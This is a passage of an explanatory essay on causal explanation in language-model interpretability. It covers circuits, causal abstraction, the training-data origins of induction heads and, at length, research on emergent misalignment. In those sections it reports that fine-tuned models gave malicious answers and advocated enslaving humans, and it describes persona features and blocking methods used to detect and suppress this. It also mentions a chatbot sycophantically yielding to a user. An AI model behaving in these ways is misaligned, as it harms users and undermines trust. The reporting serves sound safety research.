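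For each prompt, researchers hold the attention shares at their values in the original model and add error terms to correct for whatever the replacement model gets wrong. With these fixed, each feature's contribution to a later feature is a simple product, so a program can calculate all of them. The program then builds a graph from the prompt's tokens through the features to the logits and prunes it to the most important links.

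The graph describes the replacement model. With the error terms included, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two compute it in the same way. Without such corrections, the largest replacement model in the paper had the same most probable next token as the original only around half the time. Large error terms in a graph suggest that it leaves out much of the computation.

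The researchers therefore return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a feature there, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The graph is a detailed hypothesis about the results, and these checks test it by intervening on the model people want to explain.

Holding the attention shares fixed also limits what an attribution graph can show about the copying example. The graph can show that information about B moved from an earlier position to the second A, but not why the head attended to that position, which is the crucial step in the induction mechanism.

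In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address that gap without a replacement model. For a head attending from one token to another, they split the inputs to its queries and keys into contributions from earlier components. They then remove the most important contributions one by one until the calculated attention falls below a threshold. This identifies what caused the head to attend where it did, but not whether its attention affected the answer. They tested that on one task by ablating some of the contributions they had found.

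### When a simpler description is faithful

The five-step account of copying is an algorithm, and an algorithm leaves out nearly everything about the network that runs it. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such a simplification is true. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, each with variables that a person can set from outside. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a faithful abstraction if

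τ(result of intervention i on the network) = result of intervention ω(i) on the algorithm

for every intervention i that the maps cover. It must not matter whether someone intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four numbers, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs 1 if both checks gave the same answer. They also build a small network with two layers of neurons between its inputs and its output. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 exactly when x₁ = x₂, so τ can translate their values into the result of the first check.

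We can test the translation on the input 0, 0, 1, 0, for which the first check gives "equal", the second gives "unequal", and the algorithm outputs 0. We then run the network on an input that begins 1, 0, and patch the activations of the two neurons from that run into the first. In the algorithm, this changes the first check to "unequal", so the two checks agree and the output should be 1. The abstraction passes if the network's output also changes to 1, and if its output matches the algorithm's on every other swap of this kind. These swaps, which researchers call *interchange interventions*, are activation patching with a predicted result. The second layer of neurons corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction can skip steps.

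For copying, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, "the token that followed the earlier A". A researcher would run the model on A B … A and on A C … A, then replace the activations that supposedly hold this variable in the first run with those from the second. The model should now predict C. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is more demanding than ablation, because almost any damage to the model can stop it from predicting B, while few changes would make it predict C.

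Whether a model implements an algorithm depends on which translations between the two we accept. Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables produces another causal model that fits it exactly, provided that the recoding also determines what counts as an intervention. In the four-number algorithm, for instance, "whether the two checks agree" can replace the result of the second check as a variable, because it and the first result together determine the second. They connect this with an old worry in philosophy that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, almost any object implements almost any computation.

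### Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this worry applies to neural networks. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher who accepts arbitrarily complicated translations can align any network with any algorithm. They also experimented with randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the IOI task at all, and learned translations that reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on that task.

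A perfect score is therefore evidence of a mechanism only if the translation is restricted. A flexible enough translation can implement most of the algorithm itself, leaving little for the network to contribute. Many researchers allow only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace of the activations. This restriction prevents the problem but needs justification, because networks may not store every variable linearly. A useful control would be to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm in training.

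In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained MLPs on logical functions and looked for alternative explanations of their behaviour. The networks were small enough to enumerate all the candidates. They found that several circuits could each reproduce the behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also align with one network, and the same algorithm could align with different parts of it.

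In some cases, several explanations fit because the network has several mechanisms. In the example with two heads, the circuits "P alone" and "Q alone" both reproduce the behaviour, so the right conclusion is that the model has two routes. It is more troubling when two explanations disagree about what the same components compute and every available experiment fits both. Results on tiny networks don't establish how often this happens in language models, but a larger network has more candidate explanations, and nobody can enumerate them.

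Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is *consistent*, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and *specific*, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for others. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. Patching every component separately takes too long in models of this size, so they used two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate the effect of patching a component by multiplying the difference in its activation by a measure, such as a gradient, of how much the output depends on it.

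For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and whole MLPs.

| Parts and method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) |
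|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Ablating the circuit for addition, for example, could damage another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were whole MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. The model may fail without such components, but they don't explain why it gives a particular answer. The circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied so much from one example to the next that they barely describe how the model does the task in general.

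The two methods also located the circuit in largely different components. For the same task and model, on average only 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. By the same measure, EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. A claim such as "this is the circuit for addition" therefore depends heavily on the method and the size of the components.

These results count against circuits that a program assembles from approximate scores and a fixed cut-off. They are weaker evidence against a mechanism such as induction, where researchers know what each head attends to and writes, and can make specific predictions about both. Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may indicate reusable operations, which would be worth explaining in their own right.

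Low consistency may also mean that a model has no single way of doing a task. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. The groups depended largely on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small, and more on the wording in a small Pythia model. The same components often appeared in circuits from different groups but received different information. When the task was repeated in several languages, the model again reused many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A circuit found by averaging over all these prompts might not match the mechanism the model uses on any of them.

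Published claims often go further than such evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming a higher level of Pearl's causal hierarchy than the method reached. These claims typically used phrases such as "the circuit" or verbs such as "encodes". Some may only be carelessly worded, since the count depended on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs.

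### Predicting answers to unfamiliar inputs

If causal methods mostly found arbitrary alignments, their findings should be of little use on new kinds of input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this by checking whether knowing a model's mechanism on familiar prompts helps predict whether it will answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

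One of their five tasks gives the model an item's price and asks whether it lies between two amounts. The algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers yes if the price passes both checks. The researchers used interchange interventions on familiar prompts to find subspaces of the activations that behave like variables in such an algorithm. To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, they patched that prompt's activations in the relevant subspace into several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the patched runs gave the answers that the algorithm would give, they inferred that the model was still using the algorithm and predicted a correct answer. They call this method *counterfactual simulation*.

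Counterfactual simulation was compared with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The unfamiliar prompts came in ten versions, with changes such as typing errors, another language or a different currency format. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten, and on average improved the AUC by about 14% over earlier methods.

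The price task shows why probing alone can mislead. On familiar prompts, a probe at the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Much of what the probe had learned apparently correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts but did not cause them.

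The score of a probe trained on the causal variables themselves also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so finding the right activations was not enough. Moving the variables into other prompts and observing the result did hold up, but its advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. On familiar prompts from a broad test of school and university subjects, whose questions share little beyond a multiple-choice format, the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

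Huang and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the view that causal alignments are generally uninformative. They used linear subspaces, which excludes the kind of translation that Sutter and colleagues needed, and then tested the alignment on inputs they had not used to find it. Passing such a test at least rules out many alternatives that fit the original prompts equally well. It does not show that their algorithms were the only ones that fit, because another algorithm with the same intermediate variables in the same places might have predicted just as well.

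### Whether prediction and control are enough

Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025, under the name *pragmatic interpretability*, that it is a mistake to demand a unique mechanism. As Joshi and colleagues report the argument, researchers should choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to a goal they care about, and judge methods by their results on it. On this view, a steering vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or a probe that catches deception, is successful whether or not anyone can prove that it corresponds to a real variable in the network. The argument has some force, because scores that measure only how neat a set of features is, or how easy it is to describe, have turned out to be poor guides to what a model does.

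Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task matters only if it carries over to the situations people care about, and that this requires ruling out other explanations. Suppose one account of a model's internals attributes its refusals to harmful intent in the prompt, and another attributes them to certain alarming words. Both predict the model's refusals on the test prompts, but they make different predictions when someone phrases a harmful request politely, without those words. Because the test can't distinguish the two accounts, it can't show whether the method will keep working. Joshi and colleagues give examples of edits to a model that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and of probes that failed on new kinds of text.

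The reply is right about what success on a test can establish, as the price task illustrates, but it does not show that researchers always need to identify a mechanism. They can also test a method on many varied inputs, as engineers do with parts whose physics they only partly understand. That works as long as the test inputs resemble those the model will receive, which is hard to ensure when users can type anything and some try to get around the safeguards.

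Joshi and colleagues also accept that how much certainty researchers need depends on their purpose. To classify outputs with a linear probe, researchers only need to know the activations up to a change of coordinates that keeps the classes separable. To steer a model, they need to know the right subspace but not the individual variables within it. To edit one fact without disturbing others, they need to know the individual variables.

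Explaining an output requires more than being able to predict or control it. In the example with two heads, a researcher can make the failing run predict B by patching in P, and can stop the working run from predicting B by ablating both heads. This gives them full control over the behaviour, but both experiments would give the same results in a model where P was the working head and Q was a dormant backup. In that model, "it predicted B because Q copied it" would be false. To find this out, the researcher would have to look at what Q was doing on that prompt, or ablate P while holding Q at its normal value.

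## Studies that follow a cause from training data through internals to behaviour

Researchers who retrain models often ignore the internals, while most work on internals starts from a model that is already trained. Combining results from the two too quickly can lead to mistaken causal claims. Suppose one team finds that repetitive training text strengthens induction heads, and another finds that ablating induction heads stops a model from copying. It doesn't yet follow that repetitive text makes models copy *by* strengthening their induction heads.

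### What a joined explanation has to show

An explanation that runs from training data through a component to behaviour makes three claims:

1. Changing the data changes the component.
2. Changing the component changes the behaviour.
3. If the component can't respond to the change in the data, the data lose their effect on the behaviour.

An experiment that tests the last claim is called a *blocking test*. Without one, a study cannot rule out that the component carries only a small part of the effect. Suppose extra repetitive text raises the logit of B by 2 on prompts of the form A B … A, and over the same training an induction head's contribution to that logit grows from 2.5 to 3. The head's growth supplied only 0.5 of the rise, and the other 1.5 came from elsewhere in the network. Ablating the head after training would not show this, because it lowers the logit by 3, which includes the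 2.5 that the head already contributed.

The data might even have no effect on the behaviour. Suppose either of two heads in a model, P or Q, could learn to copy B, and a change in the training text causes Q to learn this instead of P. The change affected Q, and ablating Q stops the copying, but the model would have copied B even without the change.

Researchers can block a component after training or during it. In a finished model, they can set the component to the value it has in a model trained on the original data, and check whether the two models still behave differently. This tests what the trained model relies on. They can also stop the component from changing while the model learns from the new data, which tests whether training can produce the behaviour some other way. The results can differ because the model may learn to use another component when the usual one is unavailable.

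Blocking also needs controls. A constraint that stops the model from learning anything would remove the effect too, so the model should still learn other things from the data. Blocking unrelated components should leave the effect in place.

### Tracing an induction head to its training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested whether particular training texts strengthen induction heads. They adapted the influence function by using a measure f of what one attention head does in place of an output, and by restricting the calculation to that head's parameters:

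influence of z on head h = −∇ₕf(θ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z, θ)

The subscript h means that the gradients and the Hessian are taken only with respect to the head's own parameters. For an induction head, f is how much the head directly adds to the logits of the tokens it should copy, measured on repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention it gives to the preceding token.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the original settings, seeds and order of texts. For each model, they scored the 0.7 to 1.2 million training samples from the period when the head formed. They then repeated the training, either deleting roughly the top tenth of these samples or inserting a second copy of each. They deleted samples by masking their gradients, so the model learned nothing from them. As controls, they deleted or duplicated the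 same number of random samples.

Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads, and duplicating the samples made both kinds of head form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect.

The selected samples included XML and LaTeX files, program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg", all highly repetitive. Random text is therefore a weak control, since any repetitive text might have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter control that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and accounted for subject area and entropy (how unpredictable a text is). The selected samples still had the larger effect, so their scores apparently reflect more than short repeated phrases.

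Chen and colleagues also had another language model describe the patterns in the samples selected for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10% to 16% by the end of the period studied. This supports the view that the effect comes from repeated structure rather than subject matter.

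They also tested whether the head affected behaviour by ablating it at checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model while the model completed random repeated sequences, and measuring how far the logit of the correct token fell. This drop tracked the head's attention score through training, including in the deletion and duplication runs. This is good evidence that, for copying on artificial prompts, the data change the head and the head changes the output.

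There is much less evidence for larger models. Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores for OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, and the highest-scoring samples again contained repeated templates, tables and code. But they did not retrain these models, so we don't know whether deleting those samples would have changed the heads.

### When the heads form and whether they form

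Chen and colleagues found that deleting the selected samples held the heads back and that duplicating them helped. They conclude that the samples are both necessary and sufficient for the heads to develop, but their results don't support either claim well. The models trained with the samples deleted or duplicated eventually reached scores similar to those of the untreated models, so the heads could form without the selected samples. The duplication runs can't establish sufficiency because those models also learned from all the other text.

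The samples explain why a head formed at one point in training rather than later, but the head would eventually have formed without them. Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the heads' eventual formation as a collective property of the training distribution and say that the selected samples mainly affect how fast it happens.

If a developer stopped training early, the selected samples could still determine whether the model copies well or barely copies. The claim "This text caused the model to have induction heads" could therefore be true of an early checkpoint and false of the finished model from the same training run.

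In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether the heads depended on particular samples at particular times. Induction scores in the smallest model rose most steeply between roughly steps 1,200 and 2,000. Within that period, they replaced high-influence samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements also worked, so the heads did not depend on a special passage appearing at that point. In another run, they masked a random 95% of the samples, and the induction score continued to rise.

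The second result doesn't show that induction heads form without repetitive text. The masking was random, so the remaining 5% presumably contained about the same share of repetitive samples as before. Deleting the top tenth also leaves plenty of repetition. To test whether repetition is needed at all, researchers have to control it throughout the training text, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider did with small models.

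### Mediation or a common cause

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning by comparing the loss early and late in a text, as Olsson and colleagues had done. Deleting the selected samples made the models worse at using earlier text, and duplicating them made the models better at it. Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but accept that hidden confounders remain possible.

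The result fits two different causal graphs:

repetitive text → induction heads → in-context learning

induction heads ← repetitive text → in-context learning

In the first graph, the heads mediate the text's effect on in-context learning, while in the second, the text improves the heads and in-context learning separately. Chen and colleagues selected samples by their influence on one head's parameters, but deleting or duplicating a sample changes the updates to every parameter in the network. A file full of repeated table rows could also teach other heads and MLPs to use earlier text.

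Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that ablating induction heads made models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. That supports a causal effect of the heads on in-context learning, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from the duplicated samples came through the heads.

A blocking test would duplicate the samples while forcing the induction heads' parameters to follow the course they took in the run without duplication. If in-context learning no longer improved, the heads would have mediated the effect. The test would have to constrain every induction head, because samples selected for one head also strengthened the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26, so blocking only the original head could miss copying that had moved elsewhere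 in the model.

The influence scores have a related gap. They use only the induction head's own parameters, so they omit any indirect help a sample might give by strengthening the previous-token head that supplies the induction head's keys. Chen and colleagues say their method is not a complete mediation analysis. It gives strong evidence that data affect heads and some evidence that heads affect copying, but it does not include a blocking test.

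### Emergent misalignment and its controls

Researchers have come closer to tracing the full path from training data through internals to behaviour in work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad answers to one narrow kind of question starts behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans.

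Fine-tuning on any data could disturb a model's earlier safety training, so the comparison has to include a model fine-tuned on similar data with good answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison for code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated the same number of questions for each of these subjects, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question, and trained three models with different seeds on each set of answers. Only the wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and they did so in every subject. Because the questions were the same, the quality of the answers must have made the difference.

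Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that gave the most control over misalignment.

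The feature with the largest effect responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The change in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study's main comparison.

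They also varied the share of wrong answers in the data. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the answers were wrong, but the model still showed no misalignment on their tests. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health and at 75% for code. The early rise is useful as a warning, but it shows that the feature can rise without producing the behaviour. Perhaps the feature has to pass a threshold, or something else has to change as well.

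Wang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that bad answers raise the feature and that the feature can change behaviour. Steering the misaligned models away from it is close to a blocking test on a finished model, but a blocking test would set the feature to its level in a model trained on correct answers. They instead used the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. A strong enough push away from villainous speech might suppress malicious answers whatever had caused them.

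### Adding the persona during training

A *persona vector* is a simpler way to find a direction for a character trait. Another team, led by Runjin Chen, introduced the method in 2025. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to compute one for "evil". A researcher asks the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful, and keeps the answers that follow the instructions. The vector at a given layer is

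e = average activation in evil answers − average activation in helpful answers

In *preventative steering*, researchers add a multiple of e to the activations while the model trains on bad answers, then remove it afterwards. The aim is to prevent evil by pushing the model towards it during training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction itself to fit the data, because the added vector already supplies the shift. Removing the vector removes that shift.

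Kaczér and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Below, "broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage on new questions from the subject the model was trained on.

| Subject | Broad, good answers | Broad, bad answers | Broad, bad answers with vector | Narrow, bad answers | Narrow, bad answers with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
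| Code | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Law | 0.3 | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 0.1 | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

The vector removed nearly all the broad misalignment. When trained on law, medicine or security, however, the model also gave far fewer bad answers on that subject, so some of the reduction may have come from learning less of the training data. This problem affects the code result least, because the model learned to write insecure code almost as well as before. But broad misalignment in the code case was only 4% to begin with, and each figure in the table comes from a single run.

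The vector can also disrupt learning unrelated to misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on arithmetic problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own answers. Without the vector, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With a weak version of the vector it stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. Adding the vector therefore does more than block one path between data and behaviour, so these experiments support the mediation claim less strongly than the fall in misalignment suggests.

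### Blocking the features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closest to a blocking test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, then used a sparse autoencoder at the 20th of the model's 32 layers to look for features that had shifted. They kept 20 features that passed two tests. Steering the original model along the feature had to cause misalignment, and steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction had to reduce it.

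They then started again from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token of a training answer is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that fall with misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reversed the subtraction. They added up the penalties, multiplied the sum by a strength λ and added it to the ordinary training loss.

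Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. With λ at 1,000, the figure fell to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as before. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were now incoherent. In another version, which also froze the layers after the 20th, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

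Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the penalty while fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code in six domains. At one fairly strong setting, it reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average and the narrow bad behaviour by only about 4%. They repeated the procedure, with new features, on a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model, and again found large reductions in broad misalignment.

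These results pass both controls that a blocking test needs. The models still learned the narrow task, which is an especially demanding check here because that task was itself to give bad answers. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had shifted a lot, worked much less well. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that much of the bad advice's effect on general behaviour came through the features identified.

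This argument is incomplete because the penalty applies only while the model processes training answers. The features could still depart from their original level on the test questions. A researcher could test this by measuring the features on those questions and checking whether the remaining misalignment rises and falls with them.

Other methods act on internals during training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, suppresses chosen concepts in the activations while the model learns. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare their penalty with this method, but they did compare it with preventative steering, and found that the penalty reduced misalignment more for a given loss of narrow performance. This result fits with the drawbacks of adding a whole persona, as preventative steering does.

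### When misalignment returns

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main results come from one pass through the training data. When they continued training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. They considered three explanations: the 20 features might have changed meaning, the model might have found other features at the same layer or earlier, or the later layers might have learned to produce the behaviour without them.

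Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes in those layers were not needed. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes it less likely that the features had changed meaning. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the retrained model's 20th-layer activations with the original model's as it generated each token, the misalignment disappeared. Because they replaced the whole vector, this shows roughly where the new mechanism acts but not which features it uses. A second search at the same layer found new features that could steer misalignment. Penalising both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower during long training but did not eliminate it.

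The misalignment probably developed by another route. This resembles the backup heads that take over when researchers ablate a model's name-mover heads, except that here the substitute developed during training. The original features were still the cause when they were available, even though the model can become misaligned without them. But the experiment does rule out the claim that training on bad advice can make a model misaligned *only* through those 20 features.

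It is also hard to know whether a list of features is complete, because the method used to find them can miss directions that exist. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a persona direction that the standard method could not extract from a model. Transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model recovered it.

### The origin of the persona features

Fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies features that the model already has. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. On their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous characters, because they would give such answers, and the model also takes on the rest of their behaviour. This is plausible, but it makes the pre-training text a further cause, and evidence about fine-tuning doesn't establish the role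 of that text.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace the features back to that text. They compared models fine-tuned on good and bad answers in medicine, law and security, using two Gemma models, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They chose features by how much they differed between the good-answer and bad-answer versions, which excludes changes that any training on those subjects would cause. When they steered a Gemma model with one feature, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad answers. Steering with random features from the same pool of shifted features almost never had such an effect.

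Vetter and colleagues then ran the models on a million web documents to find those that activated each harmful feature most. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. But a document that activates a feature in a finished model need not have helped the model learn that feature. The documents also came from a different collection, because the models' training text is not public. The researchers accept that this part of their evidence is correlational.

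Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, they also tested whether such documents made the models misaligned, with poor results. The models trained on raw documents often produced something like a web page instead of answering. When the researchers turned the documents into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human wording as far as possible, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

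The documents increased the features' activation, and steering with the features could cause misalignment, but the documents did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. This is close to a real example of why evidence for each step separately doesn't establish a causal path. The effects of steering and the documents may differ because steering activated the features much more strongly, or because the documents also changed other things, such as the model's ability to answer questions at all.

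Vetter and colleagues had more success when a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. The larger Gemma model then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the new text was based on random documents. The documents' content therefore made a difference, but only when presented as questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the artificial answers may mainly attach an existing persona to the model's role as an assistant, rather than teach it a new one.

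It is still unknown whether the original documents created the persona. To find out, researchers would have to pre-train a new model without such documents and check whether bad answers still raise the same features and still cause misalignment. Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in their models' pre-training data and found that behaviour changed too, but they did not examine the internals.

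### Where architecture enters

All of these experiments hold the architecture constant when they test the effect of data or features. Some repeat the test in several models, but this doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Vetter and colleagues' strongest feature produced 62% misaligned answers in the larger Gemma model and only 16% in the Qwen model. These models differ in size, pre-training text, later training and architecture, and the researchers used different autoencoders for them, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture caused the difference. It does show that the effect isn't limited to one model.

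Chen and colleagues' Pythia models are more comparable because they learned from the same text. The smallest has six layers with four attention heads each, and the largest they retrained has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Only the largest showed some heads weakening while others clearly grew stronger. That could be because it has more spare heads, but it also has wider layers, and its head formed at a different point in training. Chen and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

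Freezing the later layers, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, also leaves the architecture unchanged. It changes only which parameters can learn, and the frozen layers still take part in every computation.

An experiment on copying could test all three parts of the explanation together. Researchers would vary how repetitive the training text is and whether a later attention layer can use the output of an earlier one, training models with several seeds for each combination. They would measure the strength of each model's induction heads and how well it copies unfamiliar pairs. If the combined explanation is right, extra repetition should improve this copying much more in models whose later layer can use the earlier layer's output, and preventing the induction heads from strengthening should remove most of the improvement.

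## Explanations that interpret the behaviour

People often explain a chatbot's behaviour without mentioning its training text, architecture or attention heads. If a chatbot gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, people may say it agreed because it wanted to please the user. This is an *interpretive explanation*, which makes sense of behaviour in terms of reasons, beliefs, aims or roles. Although the explanation uses the word "because", it's not obvious that wanting to please the user is a cause of the chatbot's behaviour.

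### Understanding and explaining

Scholars have long argued about the same problem in human action. In the late nineteenth century, the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted the natural sciences, which explain events by their causes, with the study of human life, which tries to understand what actions and texts mean to the people involved. A historian who asks why a general retreated wants to know how the situation looked to the general, and could not learn this from a law connecting retreats with earlier events.

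The sociologist Max Weber defined sociology as the interpretive understanding of social action, and thought that this understanding should lead to a causal explanation. One of his examples is a man chopping wood, who may be working for a wage, heating his house or working off his anger. Any of these motives would make sense of the chopping, so a motive can make sense of the action without being the man's actual motive. Weber therefore also wanted evidence from experience that such motives tend to lead to such actions.

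Finding a motive that fits is even easier with a language model. Models learn from text that people wrote, so almost anything they produce will resemble something a person might have written for a reason.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Weber's view that motives are causes later fell out of favour among philosophers. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many were convinced by the early 1960s that reasons could not cause anything. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did the most to change this with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

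Speaks (2004) sets out the argument in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. For Davidson, a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar by accident has such a reason for turning on the light but not for alerting the burglar, because they neither wanted to alert the burglar nor knew that they would.

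But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Ann wants to see her brother and believes he will be at a party. She also wants to get out of her overheated flat, and she goes to the party only because of the heat. Her wish to see her brother was real and would have justified going, yet "she went because she wanted to see her brother" is false. Davidson argued that we can account for this difference only by treating "because" as causal. Of Ann's two wishes, only the wish to escape the heat caused her to go.

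Davidson's opponents objected that reasons and actions are too closely connected in meaning to be cause and effect, since stating someone's reason redescribes what they did. Davidson replied that a description can link two events without making them one event. A patient's pain can be described as "what the dentist's drilling caused", but the drilling and the pain are still distinct events.

Another objection, once common according to Murray, was that causes fall under laws and no laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson agreed that no strict laws do, but held that the same events could still fall under physical laws when described in physical terms. The objection is weaker on the interventionist account, which requires only that changing the reason would have changed the action.

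Some philosophers still reject the causal view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some hold we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent. Others think that acting with an intention involves a purpose, which does not reduce to causal guidance. According to Glock, the real conflict is over what reasons are. If my reason for taking an umbrella is that it's raining, then my reason is a fact about the weather and not a state of my mind, though my *believing* that it's raining could still be a cause.

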